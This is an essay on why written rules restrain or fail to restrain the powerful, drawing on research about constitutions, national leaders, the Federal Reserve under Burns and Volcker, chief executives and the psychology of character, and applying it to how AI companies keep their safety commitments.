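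Madison was campaigning, and he picked two states that suited his argument. He also conceded that the war with Britain explained some of the breaches. But both sides in the Pennsylvania council accepted most of the facts, which makes them harder to dismiss as propaganda. The council also shows that a body can inspect without enforcing. It could establish that the legislature had broken the rules (a high p in the model), but nothing in Madison's account suggests that the legislators lost much as a result (a small L).

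Later that year, Madison told Jefferson in a letter that bills of rights fail when people most need them. If a rebellion frightened both the public and the government into wanting to suspend the right to challenge imprisonment in court, he wrote, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure." Roger Sherman, another supporter of the federal Constitution, thought that no bill of rights had ever bound a supreme power "longer than the honeymoon of a new married couple" unless the rulers had an interest in keeping it.

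Madison based his remedy on Sherman's exception. He wanted to divide power among people whose ambitions would lead them to defend their share, rather than rely on officials to respect a boundary. Congress would resist a president who took its powers because its members would want those powers for themselves.

### Why the powerful obey paper

In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks why that should work any better than a written prohibition. He quotes Madison's letter to Jefferson and Sherman's newspaper essay, and he treats Madison as the person who understood the problem best but didn't solve it.

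Levinson argues that Madison's design depends on two conditions. The first, which he calls incentive compatibility, is that people in power have their own reasons to act as the constitution requires. The second, which he calls institutional stability, is that the arrangement giving them power is hard to overturn. He doubts that Madison secured either. A member of Congress usually gets ahead by passing the laws voters want, and may gladly hand power to a president of the same party who will help pass them. As for stability, Madison never explained why politicians who would ignore a rule about free speech would respect a rule about who sits in the Senate.

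Levinson argues that pointing to courts as the enforcers of constitutions, as most lawyers would, leaves unexplained why, in words he quotes from Matthew Stephenson, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels." An AI company's founders and investors could likewise ask why they should submit to a board, trust or regulator that is supposed to restrain the company, and each of these enforcers has its own b, p, L and r.

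Levinson argues that procedures for making decisions can become more firmly entrenched than rules about what the decision must be. One plausible reason is that a group that loses a vote today may win under the same procedure next year, and so has reason to keep it. A ban on something the group wants offers no such chance. If this is right, a rule about who must approve a risky release may last longer than a rule that forbids the release.

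In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Barry Weingast (1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits when doing so serves their interests, and it does when enough citizens would act together against a breach.

In another example with invented numbers, a ruler's breach would make each of two groups lose 4. Resisting means a loss of 1 for each group that takes part, and it prevents the breach only if both do. A group therefore loses 1 if both resist, 4 if it does not resist, and 5 if it resists alone. It should resist only if it thinks the chance that the other group will resist is greater than one in four. Both groups would be better off if they resisted together, but they may not do so because each doubts that the other will.

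A written rule can help here even without a court. If both groups can read what the limit is, each has more reason to expect the other to notice when the ruler exceeds it. The constitution then restrains the ruler by changing what citizens expect of one another.

But the ruler can choose whom to harm. If the breach hurts only one of the groups, the other avoids the effort of resisting, and the victim cannot win alone. Weingast stresses that citizens have difficulty resolving such asymmetries by themselves. An AI company that skipped a promised safety test would put the public at risk, while its employees, if they owned shares, might profit from the earlier launch. The company would not need to silence the public so long as the employees, who would know about the skipped test, stayed loyal.

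Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, found that scholars who explain why people obey the law tend to assume either a government strong enough to punish disobedience (roughly pL) or a taste for fairness or for following rules (roughly r). They think both assumptions skip the hard part, which is explaining where the strong government or the taste came from. In their account, ordinary people punish offenders by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. This works only if some institution tells everyone what counts as an offence, in terms that are stable, open and clear. A company that keeps rewriting its safety policy makes such punishment harder, because outsiders have to agree on which version applied before they can agree that the company broke it.

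In a reply to Levinson, *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Josh Chafetz argues that Levinson overlooked political morality. Some people keep to a constitution because they feel morally bound by what their community has decided is good for it. Louis Michael Seidman (2012), in *Parchment and Obligation*, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same article. He thought Levinson had shown that constitutional obligation is a myth, and that society would not fall apart if people stopped believing in it. If Chafetz is right, Seidman's advice is risky, because the public's sense of obligation helps keep officials within the rules. Neither argument establishes how strong that sense is when obeying the rules requires a large sacrifice.

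### Measuring the gap between promise and practice

David Law and Mila Versteeg tried to measure how far governments fall short of their constitutions in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). Law summarised their method in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. Their study covered three types of right: those that protect people's physical safety from the state, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. A country scored worst if it promised many of these rights and failed to uphold them. Sudan came last, with Zimbabwe close behind. A law lecturer in Kampala had just called Uganda's constitution a farce, but Uganda was not among the worst 25.

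The score measures broken promises, not repression. Law points out that a country that promises little scores fairly well no matter how its government behaves. A dictator could therefore improve his country's score by deleting the bill of rights. The score also cannot show what effect the promises had. A wide gap may mean that a bill of rights had no effect, or that the government would have behaved even worse without one. A gap may also arise because a poor country sincerely promised healthcare but could not pay for it.

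Adam Chilton and Versteeg studied the effects of constitutional rights in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They recorded which rights appeared in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 and examined eight of those rights closely. According to Arthur Dyevre's 2023 review in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, they measured how violations changed after a country adopted a right and compared this with the record of similar countries whose constitutions had stayed the same over an 11-year period. If foreign pressure was improving conduct everywhere, both groups would improve, and the researchers would not credit the new right. They also surveyed 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries and carried out case studies in five.

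The results differed between rights that people exercise through organisations and rights they exercise individually. Governments treated people better after adopting the right to unionise, the right to form political parties or freedom of religion. Chilton and Versteeg found no such improvement for free speech, freedom of movement, the prohibition of torture, or the rights to education and healthcare. *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* attributes the difference to the organisations involved. Trade unions are not founded to defend the constitution, but a union will fight a government that tries to shut it down. It can persuade its members that the government has overstepped its limits and assure them that others will join the protest. The groups in Weingast's problem lack both the shared judgement and the assurance. An individual who wants to speak freely may have no organisation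 to provide them.

Chilton and Versteeg also ran survey experiments that suggest a written rule is not enough to rally people. They told some Turkish respondents that a ban on Wikipedia violated the free speech clause of their constitution, and some Americans that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights. Neither message changed support for the measure by much. Answering a survey is different from joining a protest, and both questions concerned security or politics, on which people may already have had firm views. Still, citizens who don't object to a breach are unlikely to punish it.

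This evidence does not prove that organisations cause governments to keep their word. Countries choose which rights to adopt, and the growing strength of unions may lead a country both to adopt a right to unionise and to respect it. The comparison group reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because constitutions cannot be assigned at random and countries differ in ways that nobody recorded. The main measure of violations comes from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, whose standards may have shifted. Dyevre considers the evidence the strongest so far on whether constitutional rights work, but he warns against treating it as settled until others have replicated it.

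Chilton and Versteeg (2025) connect these findings to the reinterpretation of rules. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, they argue that a long list of rights lets a government excuse violating one right by citing another. Russia's 1993 constitution has an unusually long list, and they describe how Putin's government cited human dignity and the protection of children and the family to justify restrictions on free speech and gender equality.

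Chilton and Versteeg also studied 96 new constitutions. The quarter with the most rights went on to have human rights scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. Across up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018, a long list of rights (the 90th percentile) was associated with a score about half a standard deviation lower than a short list (the 10th). Chilton and Versteeg say they cannot establish cause. Citizens who have suffered under a bad government may demand more rights when they write a constitution, and old, stable democracies often have short constitutions. The Russian case supports the mechanism better than the averages do, though it covers only one country.

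If the mechanism is real, it could also affect an AI company's safety framework. A company that has promised to prevent catastrophe, spread the benefits of AI widely and keep its country ahead of rivals can defend almost any release date by citing one of the three. A short policy that ranked its goals would leave the company fewer excuses.

The finding about organisations is less reassuring for people who rely on public safety pledges. Like a ban on torture, the careful release of an AI system benefits millions of people who have never met. A business customer with a contract is better placed to complain, but it will complain about its own losses. Unions, professional bodies and campaign groups might provide the organisation that the public lacks, provided they have members who care and some way of finding out what the company did.

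Even well-organised groups do not always win. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it, and reject the comparison to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. How useful a delay is depends on how long the gain from breaking the rule would last. If a rival is six weeks from launching a similar model, a dispute that delays a company's release by two months removes the advantage of going first, but if the advantage would last for years, the company can wait.

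## What the person in charge changes when the rules stay the same

A rule has less effect on someone who would have followed it anyway, so how much a constitution or a company policy adds depends partly on how much the people it binds differ from one another. One way to study those differences is to watch what happens when an organisation changes its leader and keeps its rules. But organisations rarely change leaders at random. Voters, for example, tend to remove governments during recessions. Since the economy would often have recovered anyway, the next government can get credit for a recovery it didn't cause.

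### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Their data on leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 included 77 such deaths, 57 of which had usable growth figures before and after. They excluded assassinations because an economic crisis can provoke one.

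For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth varies from year to year anyway, so a change alone doesn't show that the leader mattered. If a country's annual growth has variance σ², the difference between two five-year averages has variance 2σ²/5 even if leaders have no effect. Jones and Olken squared each difference, divided it by this expected variance, and averaged the results to get a statistic they called J. J should be close to 1 if leaders have no effect, and it was 1.31.

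From that figure they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. This is a large effect, since an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years and one growing at 3.5% doubles in about 20. The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6% of the time on one of their tests and 2% on the other. When they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

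After a leader's death, growth improved in some countries and worsened in others, with no change on average. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Machel's successor also moved towards peace with the insurgents, so this case alone can't separate the effects of one policy from those of another.

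The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 leaders who died in autocracies, J was 1.62, implying that a leader one standard deviation better adds 2.1 points a year. For the 22 who died in democracies, J was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect it for the 15 whose countries had parties. They found a similar difference between autocrats with and without a legislature.

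The natural explanation is that parties and legislatures stop a leader from doing much good or harm alone. But the method compares each leader with the next, so it detects nothing if the two are alike, however powerful both are. A ruling party that always promotes the same sort of person would produce that result without constraining anybody. Democracies also choose leaders differently and remove bad ones more easily, and Jones and Olken acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. The sample is also very small, with only nine deaths.

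### Which leaders were the good ones

Identifying which leaders made the difference is much harder. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth, using methods education researchers developed to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They compared growth under each leader with growth elsewhere in the region at the time and with growth under the country's other leaders. Of 646 leaders who had served at least three years, they could distinguish only 44 from a leader who made no difference.

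The obvious way to measure a leader's effect on growth is to take average growth during their time in office. Easterly and Pennings tested this on simulated countries in which they knew each leader's true effect, and found it less accurate than assuming that all leaders were the same. Estimates based on average growth were typically wrong by 3.2 percentage points a year, compared with 1.5 points when all leaders were assumed to be the same. The best method they could devise was wrong by about 1.3 points.

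The reason is that luck swamps the leader's contribution over a normal term. In a simplified version of their method, which leaves out lasting differences between countries, the share of a leader's record that an observer should credit to the leader is

ψ = σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_E²/T)

where σ_L is the spread in leaders' true effects, σ_E is the size of the random yearly swings in growth, and T is the number of years in office. With the values from their simulations, 1.5 and 5 percentage points, a leader who serves six years gets credit for about 35% of the record. Suppose that growth under this leader runs 4 points a year above what anyone would have expected. The best estimate of the leader's contribution is then 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 3.8. Even after six spectacular years, an observer could not rule out that the leader had held the economy back. After 30 years the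 share would rise to 73%, but few people want to wait that long to find out.

Fame was also a poor guide to which leaders made the list. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, as his reputation would suggest, but Deng Xiaoping did not appear. China's growth varies widely from year to year and was also high under most of its other recent leaders.

Easterly and Pennings also weaken the contrast between autocracies and democracies. They estimate that leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition, and 1.04 in established democracies. The gap is in the direction Jones and Olken found, but small enough to be due to chance. In the published version, *Leader value added* (2025), they conclude that leaders outside democracies are "not much more likely" to stand out as good or bad for growth. Leaders do seem to matter under weak constraints,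 but the claim that they hardly matter under strong ones is less certain.

Trustworthy leaders are hard to identify by their results. The chief executive of an AI company may have made only a few major release decisions, and if none led to disaster, that could reflect good judgement or luck.

### Burns and Volcker at the Federal Reserve

Growth figures are little help in learning what a leader did under pressure, but officials at the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, left detailed records. The Fed influences interest rates and the supply of money. If it keeps credit too cheap for too long, prices rise, but unemployment may fall first, which is tempting for a president facing an election.

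Richard Nixon believed he lost the 1960 election partly because unemployment rose. Arthur Burns, a well-known economist and loyal Republican, had warned him that year that a downturn was coming. As president, Nixon nominated Burns to chair the Fed. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes Nixon's secret recordings of conversations among the two men and others. The recordings show unusually directly how a politician pressures an independent official.

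On 10 October 1971, Nixon told Burns he did not want to "go out of town fast", apparently meaning he feared losing the next election. Burns replied that the banks already had plenty of money to lend. He worried about interest rates exploding, said he could lose control of his board, and predicted a recovery. Two months later, Burns called Nixon to report that the Fed had cut one of its main interest rates to 4.5%, its second cut in a month. He said he had done it partly to put the Fed's rate-setting committee "on notice" that he wanted more aggressive steps. Nixon was delighted and told him to "kick 'em in the rump a little."

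The committee voted unanimously for easier money four days later, although one member said he voted reluctantly, another spoke of serious doubts, and Alfred Hayes, the vice chairman, urged great caution. A committee vote is a formal check on the chair, but the members who disagreed did not use it.

Nixon kept up the pressure through his budget director, George Shultz. On Christmas Eve, Shultz told Nixon he thought a conversation about appointments to the Fed's board had shown Burns that "he doesn't have complete control." In February, Nixon told aides that war would be declared if Burns did not come round. He then told Burns that he didn't much care what the Fed did in April, because by then it would be too late to affect the November election. Nixon's staff had also leaked a proposal to enlarge the board so that he could appoint a majority, along with a false story that Burns wanted a large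 pay rise, when he had in fact suggested a pay cut. Enlarging the board would have eroded the Fed's independence by giving control of it to new people, and the threat alone may have had some effect.

Nixon won in a landslide. Inflation was 3.6% in 1972, while the government was controlling wages and prices. By Abrams's figures, it rose to 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974. Cheap money was one of several causes. The government also lifted the controls in 1973, and oil exporters drove up the price of oil that winter.

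Paul Volcker became chair in August 1979 and did nearly the opposite. In October the Fed began to restrict the supply of bank reserves and let interest rates move as a result. The rate banks charge one another for overnight loans rose above 19% in 1981. Unemployment stayed above 10% for ten months, and inflation fell below 4% by the end of 1982.

The law does not explain the difference. Congress rewrote the Fed's mandate in 1977, while Burns was still chairman. The new mandate was to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but it didn't rank these goals. Burns's successor, William Miller, chaired the Fed under the new wording for 17 months, and annual inflation rose from under 7% to nearly 12%. Volcker then used powers that Burns and Miller had also had.

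Other things had also changed by 1979. After a decade of rising prices, the public was far more willing to accept a painful cure for inflation, and Jimmy Carter appointed Volcker knowing that he favoured tighter money. If Volcker had tried the same policy in 1971, Nixon might have carried out his threats. The comparison shows that the mandate left room for very different conduct, but not how much of the difference came from Volcker himself.

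### Weak character or mistaken belief

Burns may simply have believed that easy money was the right policy, a possibility Abrams sets out fairly. The difference between him and Volcker may therefore not have been one of courage, though people often tell the story that way. Burns had argued for wage and price controls since May 1970, at first against the wishes of Nixon and his economic advisers, which someone trying only to please the president would not have done. Once the controls were in place, he could reasonably have expected them to hold prices down while easy money put people back to work. Unemployment had also risen from 5.8% to 6% just before he pushed for the December cut.

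Christina Romer and David Romer (2004) argue in *Choosing the Federal Reserve Chair* that the Fed's performance has depended mostly on its chairs' beliefs. In their account, the Fed has done well under chairs who thought that inflation was costly and that monetary policy could control it, and badly under chairs who thought otherwise. In the late 1960s, policymakers believed that somewhat higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. In the early 1970s, they were too optimistic about how low unemployment could safely go, and they doubted that a slack economy would bring inflation down. Burns told Congress in 1971 that the rules of economics were "not working in quite the way they used to". The Romers advise studying what nominees have written and said about the economy before appointing them.

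That advice might not have helped with Burns. In a 1957 book that Abrams quotes, Burns wrote that inflation was not an act of God and that a mature people should be able to avoid it. A senator who had read the book would have expected him to fight inflation. Either his beliefs changed or he stopped acting on them. Abrams leans towards political pressure because he finds it hard to explain the policy otherwise, but concedes that nobody may ever settle the matter. *The Political Business Cycle*, his later paper with James Butkiewicz, says outright that Nixon manipulated Burns and the Fed, knowing the risks to the economy.

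Burns himself may also have found the two explanations hard to separate. According to the University of Virginia Press's transcript *Richard Nixon and Arthur F. Burns on 19 March 1971*, he told Nixon that his patriotism was fierce and that he had come to Washington partly "to work with you and to help you". If Burns thought the country needed Nixon, he may have found it easy to believe the economic theory that would get Nixon re-elected.

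Volcker's firmness is almost as hard to interpret. In his memoir *Keeping At It* (2018), he recalled a meeting in the summer of 1984 at which Ronald Reagan's chief of staff, in Reagan's presence, told him the president was ordering him not to raise interest rates before the election. Volcker left without answering. He had not been planning to raise rates, so the order did not test his character, and nobody could tell from his conduct whether he had obeyed it.

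In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel (2024) used archives to record when presidents and Fed officials met or spoke between 1933 and 2016. Most of these contacts were presumably harmless, so he used the Nixon and Burns episode to work out what pressure looks like in the data, then looked for the same pattern at other times. He estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% or 8% over the following decade, with no clear gain in economic activity.

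If he is right, political pressure does a lot of harm and brings the public very little benefit. But his method treats the Nixon years as a known case of pressure. To the extent that Burns was acting on his own convictions, the estimated effect of pressure includes some of the effects of a mistaken theory.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Secure tenure helps an official who knows what is right but fears for their job, but it does nothing for one who is sincerely wrong and may keep them in office longer. A mistaken official needs colleagues who argue back and a rule that makes the official's reasoning public. Abrams concludes that the Fed should follow an explicit rule because it would limit both kinds of failure. At an AI company, choosing a chief executive of good character reduces the risk that they will give in to investors and release a dangerous model, but not the risk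 that they will release one because they honestly believe it is safe.

### Chief executives

Researchers can study many more changes of leader in companies, though few are as close to random as a sudden death. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers, each of whom had worked for at least two of some 600 large American companies. If a manager borrows heavily at one company and then at the next, while other managers at both borrow less, the habit probably belongs to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar found such habits in how managers invested, borrowed, bought other companies and cut costs. Accounting for who the managers were also explained about five percentage points more of the variation in return on assets, a measure of profitability. Managers with business degrees tended to be more aggressive, and those from older generations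 more conservative.

However, these managers didn't move at random. A board that has already decided to buy up competitors will look for a chief executive who has done it before. The person it hires then makes the acquisitions, but the board would have given another candidate the same instructions.

Results that seem to come from a leader can also be due to luck. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) tested for this by shuffling the order in which leaders served while keeping how long each one served. If leaders matter, results should change when the real leader changes, so the true order should fit the results better than most of the shuffled ones. It did for national leaders, especially outside democracies, and for sports coaches. They also found that American state governors influenced public spending and crime but not overall prosperity, and they found little evidence that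 chief executives affect how well their companies perform.

This doesn't flatly contradict Bertrand and Schoar, who found the clearest differences in what managers chose to do. A chief executive can take a company in a new direction without making it more profitable, particularly if competitors and customers limit what it can earn. For AI safety, the choices matter more than the profit. If one chief executive delays a risky model and another releases it, the two companies could earn similar profits that year while imposing very different risks on everyone else.

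The evidence so far does not address honesty, but *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith, 2015) comes closer. It compared executives at companies that US regulators had accused of accounting fraud with executives at similar companies that had not been accused. It checked whether each executive had a legal record, including traffic offences, and whether they owned unusually expensive cars, boats or houses. Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Owners of such luxuries were not, but under chief executives who owned them, the risk of fraud by other insiders grew, the company made more unintentional accounting errors, and the board tended to monitor less closely.

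That last finding suggests one way the person in charge matters even when the rules stay the same. The chief executive hires the finance director, sets the bonuses and influences how hard anyone looks for wrongdoing. The written controls may not change, but fewer people apply them.

Private conduct can predict fraud on average, but it would still be a poor way to choose a leader because it is very weak evidence about any one person. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 executives, 10 will commit fraud. Two of those 10 have a legal record, as do 5% of the honest executives. A board that rejected everyone with a record would turn away about 50 honest people to stop two fraudsters, and the other eight would remain in its hiring pool.

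Colleagues may know more about a manager than a background check can reveal. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) first examined the values that large American companies advertise on their websites. About 70% mentioned integrity, but advertising such values had no detectable relation to performance. The paper then used surveys that asked employees whether managers were honest and ethical and whether their actions matched their words. Companies that employees rated higher performed better. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a ratio of market value to assets about a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

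Success may partly explain the ratings, since people tend to think well of their bosses when the company is thriving. Performance here means financial performance, which is not the same as keeping promises to the public. The contrast between the website and the staff survey is still useful, because dishonest managers can publish a statement of values as easily as honest ones, but it is harder for them to fool the people who work for them.

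Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales also found that publicly traded companies scored lower for integrity than private ones, while the usual measures of good corporate governance made little difference. Most of those measures protect shareholders from managers, so they may do little to stop managers from breaking promises when doing so benefits shareholders. This is some reason to track what employees think of their leaders after a company goes public.

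### Choosing leaders and constraining them

If people matter most where rules constrain them least, a free hand lets a very good leader achieve more, but it also lets a bad one do more harm. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have prevented the disasters of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, but might also have held back Deng in China. Whether a constraint is worthwhile depends on how likely a bad leader is and how much harm one could do.

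Suppose a good leader without formal limits does 10 units of good and a bad one does 100 units of harm. A board can raise the chance of getting a good leader from 50% to 80% by appointing people more carefully. It can also adopt rules that halve the effect of any leader, good or bad. The numbers are again invented, and the table gives the average result.

| | 50% chance of a good leader | 80% chance of a good leader |
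| --- | --- | --- |
| Free hand | −45 | −12 |
| Rules that halve any leader's effect | −22.5 | −6 |

Better appointments and rules each improve the outcome with or without the other, so the board does best if it uses both. Better appointments help most when the leader isn't bound by rules, and rules help most when the board is bad at choosing leaders. With these numbers, the board should leave the leader unbound only if the chance that the leader is good exceeds 91%.

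If the stakes were equal, the threshold would be 50%, so the argument for constraint depends on the harm being larger than the good. Some people who run AI companies would dispute that it is, because they expect the technology to cure diseases and end poverty, and they count every month of delay as a loss. But a delay usually postpones a benefit, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. A well-designed rule can also hold back bad leaders more than good ones. If it requires an outside review before a risky release, a careful chief executive loses a few weeks on a check they would have wanted anyway.

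The 91% confidence would also have to be justified. Even with decades of data, Easterly and Pennings could rarely tell whether a president had helped or harmed the economy. A board that has worked with a founder for years has better evidence for judging the founder's honesty, but it has almost no evidence about whoever will hold the job next.

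## Where reliance on good character fails

Directors at least meet the people they appoint, but customers, voters and most officials know the head of an AI company only from interviews, essays and the word of colleagues, many of whom want that person to look good. The *Book of Lord Shang*, a Chinese work on statecraft from around the fourth and third centuries BCE, raises this objection to promoting officials for their virtue. In a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, the book says that a "worthy" man is simply one whom people call upright, and that those people are his partisans. A ruler who asks about the man's reputation will therefore hear from the same people who created it.

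A reputation for caution also helps an AI company recruit researchers and reassure regulators, so a careless chief executive has as much reason to talk about safety as a careful one. Even insiders disagree about their leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but most of the staff demanded his return. In an Ipsos poll cited by The New York Review of Books, 83% of respondents did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, but such general distrust doesn't help outsiders tell which company is the least dangerous.

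### Who wants the job

Character would be a weak safeguard if powerful jobs mostly attracted people who lacked it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, paying them more for higher numbers. No single report could prove that a student had lied, but totals far above chance showed that many had cheated. Students who reported the highest totals were more likely to want a government job.

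*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort et al., 2019) found the reverse in Denmark, where students who cheated tended to prefer the private sector, apparently because they cared more about pay. Denmark's government has little corruption, so a dishonest person gains less by joining it. Together, the two results suggest that dishonest people go where they can profit from dishonesty or earn high pay, not that power always attracts them. AI companies pay extremely well, so the Danish result isn't reassuring about them, though students' career plans are only indirect evidence about who becomes a chief executive.

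Honest candidates may also disagree about whether anyone can build a very powerful AI system safely. Those who think nobody can are unlikely to start a company to build one, so the founders will mostly be people who think they can manage the danger, including some who are wrong.

### Seminarians in a hurry

Even a well-chosen person may act differently under pressure. In December 1970, two psychologists sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to another building to record a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim whom a priest has ignored, and the rest on jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man who was working for the researchers. He was slumped in a doorway, and he coughed and groaned.

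Before each student left, an assistant told him that he was late, that the people next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) counted a range of responses as help, from telling someone about the man to refusing to leave him.

| How hurried the student was | Students | Helped | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
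| Expected now | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The students' type of religious belief did not predict whether they helped. Darley and Batson suggested that many of the hurried students were torn rather than callous, because the researchers were also relying on them. An executive racing to meet a launch date likewise has colleagues, customers and investors relying on them.

Darley and Batson's famous experiment was very small. They scheduled 47 students and analysed 40, and an assignment error put too many in the middle group. With so few students, the true rate of helping could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91% for those with time to spare, and from almost zero to 45% for those who were late. *The Good Samaritan Parable Revisited*, a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the experiment as apparently the only relevant study to have re-created the parable, so the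 exact percentages depend on data collected over three days in one alley.

The study was too small to show whether thinking about the Good Samaritan affects helping, though people often retell it as proof that it makes no difference. Ten of the 19 students assigned to speak on the parable helped, compared with six of the other 21. That gap of 24 percentage points could easily be chance, but a study this small could also have missed a large real effect. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald made this criticism in 1975, and Rasmusen (2008), in *The Good Samaritan Experiment*, also warned readers not to rely on the conclusion.

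Darley and Batson's questionnaires asked whether students valued religion as a means to something else, as an end in itself or as a search for meaning. They did not measure kindness or courage. Other research has found that disposition matters. *The relation between bystanders' behavioral reactivity to distress and later helping behavior* describes a virtual-reality experiment about a violent conflict, in which people who intervened had more sympathetic dispositions than those who did not.

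### Whether anyone has a stable character

Some philosophers drew a larger conclusion from experiments like this one. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. People call a man heartless for passing a victim, when most others in his place would have done the same. John Doris took a more moderate view in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people have narrow, local traits, such as being honest with friends about money, but doubted that many have a general honesty that holds across very different situations.

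Both relied partly on a study from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. A child who cheated on one kind of test was only slightly more likely to cheat on another. The average correlation between tests was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Critics replied that the experiments tested a crude idea of character. Rachana Kamtekar argued in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that a virtue is a way of reasoning about what to do, and that two equally virtuous people may act differently because they see the situation differently. Defenders of Aristotle add that he thought full virtue was rare, so an experiment in which most people behave badly doesn't refute him. Psychologists also note that a person's average behavior over many occasions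 is much more consistent than their single acts.

The last reply can be made exact. If any two acts correlate at r, the average of n acts correlates with the average of n others at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and nine acts in each average, the result is 0.73, which looks a lot like stable character. But the average of n past acts correlates with a single future act at only

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

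The average of nine past acts correlates at 0.41 with a person's next act, and even an endless record cannot raise the correlation above √0.23, or 0.48. Perfect knowledge of someone's past would therefore explain less than a quarter of the variation in what people do on one occasion.

Adults who run companies may be more consistent than schoolchildren, and the formulas assume that every situation is equally related to every other. Still, the formulas show how the critics can be right about character without giving a board much reassurance. An employer who wants a generally honest accountant can rely on average behavior over thousands of entries, but people worried about the release of a dangerous AI model care about a single decision, perhaps made late at night when a competitor is about to launch.

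Doris gave practical advice that applies whichever side of the argument is right. People who know that situations affect their conduct should avoid risky situations rather than count on resisting temptation once they are in them. Stanford SPARQ, a centre that applies psychology to practical problems, recommends reducing time pressure to make people more responsive to others' needs. A company could do this by setting a minimum testing period before anyone knows when a rival will launch.

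### What power does to people

A person may also change after getting the job. In *Does power corrupt or enable? (2012)*, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues proposed that the effect of power depends on moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. They surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants wrote about a time they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each participant could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved a person's odds in a $100 lottery, but the pool would run out if the group took too much.

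People who had written about an ordinary day took roughly 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5. Power seemed to free people to act on the values they already had, which supports relying on good character more than the saying that power corrupts does.

However, the participants felt powerful only for about as long as it takes to write an essay, and they had little at stake. Neither the study's one survey nor its one experiment followed anyone through years of running a company. Moral identity is also self-reported, and a candidate for chief executive would know which answers to give.

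In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) put some participants in charge of one follower and others in charge of three, and varied how many ways each leader could divide money with their followers. More worryingly, leaders with three followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way than leaders with one. If that also happens outside the laboratory, leaders could lose some of the judgement for which people trusted them and be in a poor position to notice. The experiment was again brief, and comparing one follower with three gives only weak evidence about the effect of going from three to 5,000.

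### Designing for ordinary rulers

Han Fei, a Chinese thinker of the third century BCE, designed his system of government for mediocre rulers, because kings inherited their thrones and heredity rarely produces brilliance. He argued that sages and monsters each appear perhaps once in a thousand generations, so a state that waits for a sage will spend almost all its time in disorder. Honest officials were also scarce. By his count, his state had no more than ten honest men to fill hundreds of posts.

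Modern companies choose their leaders more carefully, but the chance that every leader will be trustworthy still falls with each succession. If each new chief executive has an 80% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that the next three all are is 0.8³, or about 51%. Founders can postpone this problem by keeping control, as Anthropic's have, but not forever.

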